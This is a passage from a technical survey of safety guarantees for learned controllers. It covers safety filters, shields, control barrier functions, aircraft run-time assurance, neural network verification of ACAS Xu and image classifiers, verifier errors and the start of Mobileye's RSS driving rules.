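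Improvement bounds can still be too loose to guarantee anything. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that for a response of 4,096 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model produces one at a time), the classical bound allows an error of 1,677 when the maximum reward is 1. The paper is also the best evidence that these theorems can help in practice, because its analysis identified a specific fault in the program, and fixing it narrowed the implementation gap. The error depends on the largest divergence at any token, which PPO's clipping doesn't control. The proposed algorithm therefore discards every response in which the divergence is too large, and its improvement bound is no longer vacuous.

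An algorithm inspired by a theorem may work well for reasons other than the one the theorem gives. Engstrom and colleagues found that PPO can do well without clipping. *Trust-Region-Free Policy Optimization for Stochastic Policies* (Sun and Ellis, 2023) proves the same guarantee of steady improvement without a trust region, and its algorithm outperformed both TRPO and PPO. Since the theory is compatible with quite different designs, choosing between them requires experiments.

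This is acceptable for reward, because researchers can easily measure it and discard ideas that fail, but the guidance has been less reliable for safety. CPO's main theoretical advantage over Lagrangian methods was its limit on cost after every update, yet an engineer who chose CPO for that reason in 2019 would have picked the method that broke its limits more. Even a tight version of the CPO theorem would cover only average cost, so a limit that must hold at every step needs something else, such as a filter that checks each action while the policy runs.

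## Safety filters that override a learned policy

CPO tries to train a policy that respects its limits. Engineers can instead leave the policy unproved and place a small supervisor between it and the actuators. The supervisor passes safe commands through and changes unsafe ones. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues call this *run-time assurance* in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). The safety proof involves only the supervisor and a model of the plant, so it covers any policy, and engineers don't have to repeat it after retraining. Hobbs and colleagues think engineers still need some confidence in the policy itself.

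The supervisor must check whether the system can stay within its limits, not just whether it is within them now. A car heading for a wall two feet away at 100 miles per hour has not yet crashed, but it needs 125 metres to stop when braking at 8 m/s². Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the *constraint set*, which contains every state within the limits, from the *safe set*, a smaller region in which some controller can keep the system forever.

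### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture, from the 1990s, combines an unverified advanced controller with a simple, verified baseline controller. A decision module switches between them. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a set of recoverable states, all within the limits, that the system never leaves while the baseline controller is running. Because the module checks only at intervals, it must switch before the system reaches the edge of this set. If a robot can move at 2 m/s and the module checks ten times a second, the module must switch while the robot is still at least 0.2 metres inside the edge.

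The learned policy can operate only in the region that the baseline's proof covers, so the module takes over more often than necessary if the proof covers only part of the safe region. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) enlarge the covered region by switching among several baseline controllers. Their design kept a mobile robot safe when they injected faults and when the advanced controller was a policy trained to imitate demonstrations.

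The baseline controller itself may be too complex to verify. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the proof of its safety with checks made while the system runs. In one case study, neural networks steered groups of F-16s and occasionally issued unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions.

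### Shields built from a finite model

A *shield* applies the same idea to a model with finitely many states and actions. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) treats safety as a game in which a state is safe if the controller has a strategy that keeps the system within the limits whatever the environment does. A computer can find these states by starting with every state within the limits and repeatedly removing those where every action might lead outside the remaining set, until there are none left to remove. The shield then allows only actions that are certain to keep the system in the set.

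In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), the shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions or replaces an unsafe action after the learner chooses it. Both versions protect the system during training as well as after it, provided the finite model captures everything relevant to safety.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes shields for two small grid worlds, one with lava beside a slippery path and one with a pursuer. The engineer can set how much risk the shield allows. The software generates the model directly from the simulated world, so the model matches the world exactly in these tests. A model of a real robot can't be generated this way. The number of states also grows quickly with the number of variables, and ten variables with 100 values each give 10²⁰ states.

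### The barrier condition and the nearest safe action

For systems that move continuously, engineers often use a *control barrier function*, a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, combined such functions with real-time optimisation. In its simplest form, the barrier condition is

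dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. The system may approach the edge, but ever more slowly as h shrinks. If the condition always holds, h(t) is at least h(0)e^(−αt), so a system that starts inside the safe set never leaves it.

Suppose the state follows dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u. The condition then becomes a linear inequality in the action, aᵀu ≥ b, where a = gᵀ∇h and b = −αh − ∇h·f. The filter chooses the action closest to the policy's command that satisfies this inequality. If the command v already satisfies it, the filter changes nothing. Otherwise the nearest safe action is

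u = v + a(b − aᵀv)/‖a‖²,

the projection of v onto the edge of the allowed region. With several constraints, or with limits on the actuators, a computer solves a small quadratic program at every step.

The program must always have a solution, and *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) notes that it does if h is a true barrier function, meaning that at every safe state, some available action satisfies the condition. For a car, the engineer has to subtract the braking distance from the distance to the wall, because the brakes take time to reduce the speed. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives tests for whether safety and actuator constraints can conflict and leave no feasible action.

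The condition also guarantees only the constraint that h describes. *When are safety filters safe?* (2025) shows that a filter can enforce this constraint while another part of the system's state grows without limit.

### A cart approaching a wall

Suppose a cart is x metres from a wall and moves at a commanded velocity u, which is negative towards the wall, so dx/dt = u. With h = x and α equal to 1 per second, the filter requires u ≥ −x. If the policy commands 2 m/s towards the wall from 3 metres away, the filter leaves the command unchanged. At 1 metre, it reduces the same command to 1 m/s. If the policy always approaches the wall as fast as the filter allows, dx/dt = −x, so the distance shrinks as e^(−t) and never reaches zero.

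Suppose the actuator delivers *m* times the commanded speed, where *m* is positive. In the worst case dx/dt = −mx, so x = x₀e^(−mt). This is always positive, so *m* changes how fast the cart approaches the wall, but the cart never touches it. Unlike Doyle's LQG controllers, this filter tolerates any such gain error, because the speed it permits falls to zero at the wall and multiplying zero by *m* still gives zero.

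An unmodelled drift of 0.1 m/s towards the wall, perhaps from a sloping floor, has a different effect. The worst case is now

dx/dt = −x − 0.1 = −(x + 0.1).

x + 0.1 decays to zero, so x tends to −0.1. If the limit is a line on the floor, the cart settles 0.1 metres past it. If the limit is a real wall, a cart that starts 1 metre away reaches it after 2.4 seconds and is moving at 0.1 m/s when it hits. A sensor that overstates the distance by 0.1 metres has the same final effect, because the filter then allows u = −(x + 0.1).

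Delay limits the gain error that the filter can tolerate. If the filter acts on the distance measured τ seconds ago, the worst case is dx/dt = −mx(t − τ), where x is the distance to the limit and m is the actuator's actual strength divided by its assumed strength. The cart then crosses the limit whenever mτ exceeds 1/e, or about 0.37. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, an actuator four times too strong can cause contact.

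### Robust conditions and the room they cost

*Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) proves the general version of the drift result. Under a small enough disturbance, the system stays near a set somewhat larger than the intended one, and the excess grows with the disturbance. *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018) calls this property *input-to-state safety*. For the cart, the excess is the drift divided by α. Raising α to 10 per second would reduce the excess to 1 centimetre, but the cart could then approach the wall ten times as fast and would tolerate only a tenth of the delay.

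A robust condition restores the original limit by adding the largest expected drift, D:

u ≥ −x + D.

With D = 0.1, the worst case under the full drift is dx/dt = −x again, so the cart never crosses. Without drift, however, the cart can't get closer than 0.1 metres, and the filter pushes it away if it starts nearer than that. The engineer accepts losing those 10 centimetres of floor so that the cart is safe when the floor slopes.

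*Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2021) recovers some of this room by letting the added term shrink as the cart gets farther from the limit. If the term is 0.1e^(−10x), the cart remains safe under the same drift and can come within 5.7 centimetres of the limit when there is no drift.

If the uncertainty is large, there may be no action that satisfies all of the filter's conditions. Between two walls 2 metres apart, the conditions for the two walls require the speed u to be at least −x + D and at most 2 − x − D. No speed satisfies both if the uncertainty D is above 1 m/s.

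Errors in the estimated state create a similar choice. According to *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026), one kind of robust barrier strongly protects the original safe set but may not exist when the errors are large. A second kind can always be built from an ordinary barrier, but its fixed settings don't adapt to the size of the error, so safety violations are still possible.

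### Neural barriers and learned dynamics

For a complicated robot, nobody may be able to write down h. Researchers then train a neural network to serve as h by making it satisfy the barrier condition at many sampled states. They can train a neural Lyapunov function the same way to show that the robot returns to a target. A network that satisfies its condition at a million samples can still fail between them, so it is only a candidate certificate until a sound verifier has checked the whole region. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) does this check using linear bounds on the network. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) checks the certificate while the system runs. Both approaches still depend on the model of the robot's motion.

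*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) tested neural barriers, trained only on synthetic warehouse data, on a delivery robot. The robot completed all ten obstacle courses with either of two barriers, and seven with the best unfiltered planner. If filtering made no difference, all three failures would fall on the unfiltered side by chance about one time in ten, so the comparison is only suggestive. Model mismatch or sensor noise may have caused the barrier's value to dip below zero at times, where the guarantee doesn't apply. A physical buffer around the obstacles prevented collisions.

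A neural network can also replace the filter's optimisation to save computing time. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) offer such an approximation in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, but state that the formal guarantee applies to the exact version.

If a learned model predicts the cart's speed to within D, the robust condition above is valid, but it is hard to justify D for states the robot has not yet visited. The unknown norm in SafeOpt poses a similar problem. *FAITH* (2026) cites SHIELD, a 2025 method for humanoids that applies the barrier condition in expectation to learned dynamics. SHIELD therefore constrains only an average, as CPO's cost limit does.

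### Conformal margins and robots that change behaviour

*Conformal prediction* sets a margin from recorded errors without a model of what caused them. Suppose a robot predicts the paths of pedestrians, and engineers record the largest prediction error in each of 99 runs. They use the 90th smallest of these errors as the margin q. If the old runs and the next one are *exchangeable*, meaning that their joint probability doesn't depend on their order, the largest error in the next run is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it is at most q with at least 90% probability. A robot that keeps the required distance plus q from the predicted path is then safe with at least that probability.

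A robot's own behaviour can break exchangeability. For example, engineers might record pedestrians near a slow car, compute a small margin and use it to let the car drive faster. Pedestrians react to the faster car, so the new runs no longer come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. Recomputing the margin from the new runs changes the car's behaviour again. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny, 2025) calls this an endogenous distribution shift. An iterative method that accounts for it raised success rates by up to 9.6% in simulations with two or three agents.

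In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) simulated a pedestrian who moves away from a car, and used a predictor that ignores this reaction. The predicted region was supposed to contain the pedestrian's path in 90% of runs. With a fixed margin, computed once, that share fell to nearly zero. It was also nearly zero at first when the margin was recomputed after each policy change, but it recovered once the margin stopped changing. A path that leaves the predicted region does not necessarily end in a collision, and in a second simulation, with quadcopters trained to avoid each other, all the methods avoided collisions.

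The repair increases the margin by the most that other agents' paths could change in response to the new policy. In the car simulation, this kept the share at its target. The proof requires a safe initial margin and a limit on how strongly people react to a change in the car's commands. That limit is harder to know than the slope of a reactor's temperature. The theorem that the margins converge requires a combined sensitivity below 1/3, so it does not cover the quadcopter test, which used 0.6, although the margin still settled in that test.

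### Tests on walking robots

Yamaguchi, Bena and colleagues (2026), in *Layered Safety*, rolled balls at a four-legged robot and a humanoid. A predictive filter plans a short path ahead, and a real-time filter corrects each command using a robust barrier condition. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the robot avoided every ball:

| Test | Predictive filter | Real-time filter | Both |
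|---|---|---|---|
| One slow ball | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| One fast ball | 60 | 30 | 100 |
| Two balls | 70 | 40 | 90 |
| Three balls | 70 | 50 | 80 |
| Humanoid, one ball | 60 | 100 | 100 |

The theorem guarantees safety if the robot accurately follows the speeds that the filter commands. Yamaguchi and colleagues attribute the real-time filter's failures to the fact that it does not plan ahead and that its model does not limit the robot's speed, so for faster balls it commanded speeds the legs could not reach. The predictive filter failed because it updated too slowly. Combining the two filters helped, but the robot still failed to avoid at least one ball in a fifth of the hardest trials.

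*Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) reproduced a drift similar to the cart's by sending a four-legged robot across a slippery, sideways-sloping ramp. With an ordinary barrier filter, which assumed no disturbance, the robot consistently slid over the limit, as it did with no filter. A filter that allowed for random disturbances succeeded in four of five runs, with an external camera system supplying the robot's position.

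Robots that rely on their own sensors have noisier state estimates. *CBF-RL* (2025) reports that this noise hinders explicit filters on real humanoids, and uses barrier functions during training so that the policy can work without a filter afterwards. The resulting policy may be safer, but it is still a learned policy, and no filter checks its actions.

A filter can also prevent one failure and lead to another. In *Winning a Won Game* (2026), a four-legged robot had to jump a gap. A filter designed only to avoid falls rarely let it complete the jump. A second filter, designed also to reach the far side, often got it across but didn't require a safe landing. A third, which also accounted for the landing and what followed, succeeded significantly more often in 1,000 simulated attempts and worked in a hardware demonstration.

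### Run-time assurance on aircraft

In September 2024 a barrier-based filter supervised a human pilot in a modified F-16. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe 14 tests in which the pilot often tried to break the limits on purpose. The filter repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and takes h as the smallest safety margin along it. It then commands

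u = (1 − λ)u_pilot + λu_backup, with λ = e^(−βh),

where β sets how late it intervenes. At the edge of the safe set λ is 1, and the backup has full control.

The aircraft stayed within its altitude limits and out of forbidden airspace, but it went outside its acceleration limits of 0.2 to 4 g by fractions of a g. The filter had kept the commanded acceleration within those limits, and in the model the aircraft could not overshoot a command, but the real actuators behaved in a more complicated way. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, and reducing the bobbing would have given the pilot less authority.

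Singletary and colleagues report a 100% success rate, evidently counting runs with these overshoots as successes. Fourteen successes would ordinarily be compatible with a failure rate of 19%, though a pilot who tries to violate the limits tests the filter harder than routine flying would. None of these tests used a learned policy.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force introduced on F-16s in 2014, has the longest operational record. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital terrain map. It waits until a crash is imminent, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The pilot can override it. Air Combat Command requires it to activate only when necessary, so that pilots can still fly low and maneuver hard.

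In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn of nearly 9 g. Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds before Auto GCAS recovered it, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) quotes a Lockheed Martin executive as saying that the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s by December 2026. Israel is about to install it, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will too.

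This is strong evidence that the system prevents deaths, because an unconscious pilot in a steep dive would almost certainly have crashed, but it doesn't establish a failure rate. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), states that the system can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 crashes into terrain. But a count of saves leaves out any failures, and even 12 saves with no failures would be compatible with a failure rate of 22%. The system also depends on GPS and its terrain map, and it doesn't cover mid-air collisions, which AFRL puts at about 24% of F-16 losses. A combined system for both dangers has passed flight tests but lacks a suitable data link between aircraft.

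Auto GCAS has had to save only about one F-16 a year in a fleet of hundreds, because trained pilots rarely come close to hitting the ground. A learned policy that earns more reward near a safety limit could trigger its filter on every flight, so small errors in the filter's model would matter far more often.

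## Verified neural networks in aircraft and image recognition

A safety filter checks each of a learned policy's actions while the policy runs. If the policy is a neural network, engineers can also check the network before they deploy it. A *neural network verifier* takes a trained network, a region of possible inputs and a limit on the output. It proves that the output stays within the limit for every input in the region, finds an input that breaks the limit, or stops without an answer. The proof applies to one set of weights, so engineers have to run the verifier again whenever they retrain the network.

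### A two-neuron network by hand

Most of the networks that researchers verify consist of *ReLU* neurons. Such a neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, then outputs the result if it is positive and zero if it is not. Suppose a network has one input x, which lies between −1 and 1, two neurons a and b, and one output y:

a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, 2x − 1)

y = a − b.

We want to prove that y never exceeds 0.6. *Exact search* goes through every combination of neurons that are on (positive) or off (zero). Within each combination the network is a simple linear formula:

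| a | b | Inputs x | Output y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| on | off | 0 to 0.5 | x | 0.5 |
| on | on | 0.5 to 1 | 1 − x | 0.5 |
| off | on | none | – | – |

The output never exceeds 0.5, which proves the property. But the number of combinations doubles with each additional neuron, so a network with 300 neurons has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations.

*Bound propagation* pushes ranges through the network instead of listing combinations. Here a and b both lie between 0 and 1, so y is at most 1. This is true but too loose, because it pairs the largest a with the smallest b, and no single x produces both. A tighter version keeps track of x by enclosing each neuron between straight lines. The line (x + 1)/2 is never below a, and the line (2x − 1)/4 is never above b, so

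y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − (2x − 1)/4 = 0.75.

This is still not enough, so the verifier splits the problem at x = 0, where neuron a switches on. If x is at most 0, both neurons are off and y is 0. If x is at least 0, a equals x and b is at least x − 0.5, so y is at most x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. This completes the proof after one split.

Combining bounds with splits in this way is called *branch and bound*. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the best tools now run it on graphics processors, using linear bounds.

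### Reluplex and the ACAS Xu networks

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) made exact search practical for networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could handle. It also proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. The program extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. It treats each neuron's input and output as separate variables and allows temporary mismatches between them while it looks for an input that breaks the property. It repairs the mismatches one at a time, and splits a neuron into separate on and off cases only after five repairs have failed to settle it. Splitting about 10% of the neurons often fixed all the rest as on or off.

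Reluplex was tested on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system regularly issues one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its designers had computed the best advisory for each situation and stored the results in a table of over 2 gigabytes, which is too large for older avionics, according to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020). Researchers therefore trained 45 networks to approximate the table, reducing the storage needed to less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude.

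Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on many networks and some on only one:

| Property | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|
| With a distant, much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold (lower is better) | Proved for 41 networks, timed out on 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | Proved for 1 network, refuted for 35 |
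| With an intruder directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict" (two properties) | Both proved for 42 networks |
| Consistent advice in a particular region (six properties, one network each) | Four proved, one refuted, one timed out |

The 35 refutations led to no repairs. Katz and colleagues judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory even when the intruder is far away, so the specification was at fault. The single refutation in the last row was a real defect, an input on which the network disagreed with the table, and the team planned to retrain the network.

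One of these proofs took 50 hours. In the 2026 competition, which checks the first four properties on all 45 networks, three tools settled all 186 cases with a time limit of under two minutes per case, proving 139 and refuting 47.

### From one decision to a whole flight

Each of these properties concerns a single decision. Suppose the intruder is directly ahead, and the network advises a strong left turn one second and a strong right turn the next. Both advisories satisfy the proved property, but the aircraft flies almost straight at the intruder. Two of Reluplex's developers later called such properties "only sanity checks".

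*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) analyzes the network together with a model of the aircraft's motion, an approach called *closed-loop verification*. Julian and Kochenderfer divided all possible encounters into small cells and used a verifier to find every advisory the network could give in each cell. They then used the aircraft model to calculate which cells the encounter could reach one second later, and repeated this step. If the set of reachable cells stops growing without including a near mid-air collision, the system is safe indefinitely within the model. They defined a near mid-air collision as separation of less than 500 feet horizontally and less than 100 feet vertically.

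The method proved two simplified systems safe, one that advises climbs and descents and one that advises turns. The proofs depended heavily on their assumptions:

| Change to the assumptions | Result |
|---|---|
| Vertical acceleration differs from the expected value by up to 5 ft/s² | Still proved safe |
| Vertical acceleration differs by up to 6 ft/s² | Proof fails |
| Pilot takes up to three seconds to respond to climb and descent advisories | Proof fails until a rule prevents repeated reversals |
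| Turn rates differ slightly from the expected values | Proof fails until retraining, which causes more alerts |
| Position measurements in the turning system are wrong by up to 5% | Proof fails |
| Intruder flies as fast as the protected aircraft (turning system) | Proof fails |

A failed proof doesn't show that a collision can happen, because the cells include encounters that can't actually be reached. But two of the proofs plausibly failed because, when pilots responded slowly or positions were uncertain, the network could keep reversing its advice until the aircraft collided.

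Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined the 45 prototype networks. They made only favourable assumptions: the sensors were perfect, the protected aircraft followed each advisory exactly and immediately, and the intruder flew straight at constant speed. They rounded the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid and worked backwards from every possible collision to see whether an ordinary encounter could lead to it. Their program usually found such encounters within a minute, and the collisions also occurred when Bak and Tran replayed them without rounding. In one, the protected aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the network turned it back into danger.

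Testing could easily have missed many of these cases. The original collision-avoidance system had gone through 1.5 million simulated encounters. When Bak and Tran ran the same number of random encounters under their own assumptions, they found an average of 17 collisions between aircraft at the same altitude. When the altitude difference was shrinking, the average was 0.07, so a team would have about a 93% chance of seeing no collisions.

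Safety could be proved only for the rounded system, and only at restricted speeds. One proof covers protected aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, faster than an airliner cruises. Another covers a single pair of speeds, 200 feet per second for the protected aircraft and 185 for the intruder. The original system allows a collision when the protected aircraft flies at 964 feet per second. Both proofs rule out collisions only at moments one second apart. Two aircraft approaching head-on at a combined 2,000 feet per second can cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in half a second, so the proof for fast aircraft does not exclude every collision even within its own model.

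Networks that had passed most of the 2017 checks could still steer an aircraft into a collision under ideal conditions, so those proofs were very weak evidence of safe flight. These counterexamples do not show that the prototype would have increased the number of collisions, because a system can cause a few and still prevent many. Designers usually judge such a system by how many near-collisions it prevents overall.

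Later methods remove some of the assumptions about time. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) analyses a network that steers a taxiing aircraft, treating the network as if it acted continuously. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) presents a method for proving safety over unlimited time. The method can use an existing proof of which manoeuvres are safe, so the verifier only has to check that the network chooses no others and doesn't have to analyse the aircraft's motion. The assumptions about sensors are harder to remove. ACAS Xu gets its inputs from equipment such as transponders, radar and cameras, and a proof about the network does not cover an intruder that this equipment fails to detect.

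### Certified image recognition

The inputs of a collision-avoidance network have a clear meaning, so engineers can specify which inputs describe an intruder directly ahead. In image recognition, nobody can define the set of all pictures of a stop sign, so researchers start from one picture and prove that no sufficiently small change to its pixels alters the label the network assigns.

*Randomised smoothing* does this without analysing the network's neurons. The program makes many copies of the picture, adds random Gaussian noise to every pixel of each copy, and has the network classify them all. The most common label becomes the answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that this answer can't change as long as the picture changes by less than

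R = (σ/2)[Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)].

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the most common label and the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, Φ⁻¹(p₁) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(p₂) is −2.33, so R is about 1.16.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the picture, and changing the picture moves the whole cloud. The label changes soonest if the boundary between the two labels is flat and perpendicular to the direction the cloud moves. If 99% of the cloud is on one side, that boundary is 2.33 standard deviations, a distance of 1.16, from the centre, and the label changes only when the centre reaches it.

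The program has to estimate p₁ from a sample. If about 690 noisy copies all receive the same label, it can conclude with 99.9% confidence that p₁ is at least 0.99. The remaining 0.1% is the chance that an unlucky sample makes the estimate too high. The guarantee covers only the vote over noisy copies, so it doesn't apply if an engineer deploys the original network to save computing time.

A radius of 1.16 is small. It limits the square root of the sum of squared changes to a picture's colour values, which run from 0 to 1. In a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, every colour value can change by about 5 brightness levels out of 255. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of 1.73, which is outside the ball. Most of the changes that a camera meets in use, such as a shadow, fog, a sticker on the sign or a slightly different viewpoint, are also outside it. The ball can also include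 pictures that should get a different label, as Tramèr and colleagues showed with small changes that altered what a picture depicted.

Some researchers certify networks against physical changes instead. One set of problems in the 2026 competition concerns a camera that moves or turns in a room, and the best tools proved 93 of its 100 cases. But the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees.

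Training a network to be easier to certify also lowers its accuracy. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test pictures that a network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that no permitted change alters the label. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, trained six networks with recent methods that make such proofs easier, and the table shows results for three of these networks. The verifier used bound propagation with splitting, not randomised smoothing, and every colour value could change by up to the stated amount.

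| Picture set | Permitted change | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.9% | 28.4% |

The network trained for changes of 8/255 mislabels 43% of the unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, even though the dataset has only ten kinds of object. That error rate would make it unusable for a safety-critical task even if its certified accuracy were as high as its ordinary accuracy. Computing time also limits verification. For a wider network trained for changes of 2/255, the verifier produced no result for 14% of the pictures within 1,000 seconds each.

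### Rounding in deployed networks

Most of these proofs have the implementation gap described earlier. They assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, but deployed networks normally use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. Rounding makes a sum depend on the order of addition, and different chips and programs add numbers in different orders. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) compared several ways of running the same network and found that their outputs usually differed slightly after just one layer.

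Rounding can also break a property that holds for real numbers. In exact arithmetic, the function x/(|x| + 1), which some networks use in place of ReLU, never decreases as x grows. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in 32-bit arithmetic where the computed value falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.9374999 at about x = 15.000003.

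Such differences are most likely to matter when a proof holds by a very small margin. Szász and colleagues found in 2025 that all the verifiers they tested were unsound for deployed networks. Verifiers often use floating-point numbers too. Katz and colleagues used them in Reluplex because exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower, and they acknowledged that their checks on rounding error did not guarantee soundness.

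One remedy is to verify the program that runs, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 small programs with known answers, ranging from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs and an incorrect one on 3%, so about one in five of the verdicts they gave was wrong. The verifiers could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. They have improved since 2023 but are not yet ready to certify a whole network.

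*Fixed-point arithmetic* prevents much of the problem. It stores numbers as integers with a fixed scale, and integers give the same sum in any order unless the total exceeds the available range. Rounding happens only at known steps and within a known limit, which a verifier can include in its proof. The engineer has to convert the network, verify the converted version and accept any loss of accuracy.

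If the deployed system rounds its inputs to a grid, as in Bak and Tran's work, engineers can also check a network with few inputs by running it on every grid point and recording the answers. This works for a network of any size or type, provided the deployed computer reproduces those answers. It is impractical for images because the number of grid points grows too quickly with the number of inputs.

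### Errors in the verifiers

The 2026 competition gives a good picture of the scale and reliability of current tools. Its main track tested 13 tools on 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of them. It proved all 18 properties of an image network with 138 million parameters, and it was one of three tools that settled all 12 problems about neural safety certificates like those used in safety filters. But a network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. On 45 problems about traffic-sign networks with at most 1.7 million parameters, the tools found 36 counterexamples and no proofs.

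The organisers recorded 1,135 incorrect or unsupported answers from eight of the tools. Agate, an early prototype, produced 955 of them, and its author partly blames its poor result on a last-minute bug that made its counterexamples invalid. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94, and the winner had one. Vibecheck, which Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second. It settled 92% of the problems with no recorded errors.

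A false proof can go unnoticed, though, because the organisers don't know the right answer to most problems. They treat a proof as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it. Even if the other tools would have caught every mistake, Vibecheck's 1,947 proofs without a recorded error are compatible with a rate of about one false proof in 650. To test for false proofs, the competition includes some problems with known answers and others with counterexamples that are deliberately hard to find.

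Rounding complicates checking even a counterexample. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that met the specification only within a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same property could both count as correct. In 2026, a counterexample could overturn a proof only if it met the specification with no tolerance when the organisers ran it on a fixed version of the software. Ladner and colleagues concede that this settles borderline cases only for that version.

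A more thorough remedy is a *proof certificate*, a record of every step in the argument that a small, separate program can check. Users would then have to trust the checker instead of a large verifier, whether people or an AI wrote the verifier. Katz and colleagues suggested this in 2017, and Ladner and colleagues call it a long-term goal for the competition. A certificate that assumes exact real-number arithmetic would still not cover rounding in the deployed network, so engineers would need one that accounts for the arithmetic of the machine that runs it.

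## Automated driving, formal rules and crash statistics

Driverless cars let us compare a safety theorem with a long record of use. The theorem comes from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and the longest record comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Waymo's cars don't run Mobileye's software, so their record doesn't test the theorem, but both are used to argue that a driverless car is safe enough for public roads.

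### Mobileye's safe distance

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The rules constrain a car's actions however it chooses them, so the policy can be a neural network.

The simplest rule is not to hit the car in front. In the worst case, the car in front suddenly brakes hard, while the car behind speeds up until it notices and only then brakes. The smallest safe gap is

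d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B),

or zero if this is negative. Here *v* and *w* are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, and *a* is the highest acceleration during that time. The rear car can be relied on to brake at a rate of at least *b*, and the rule assumes that the front car never brakes harder than *B*.

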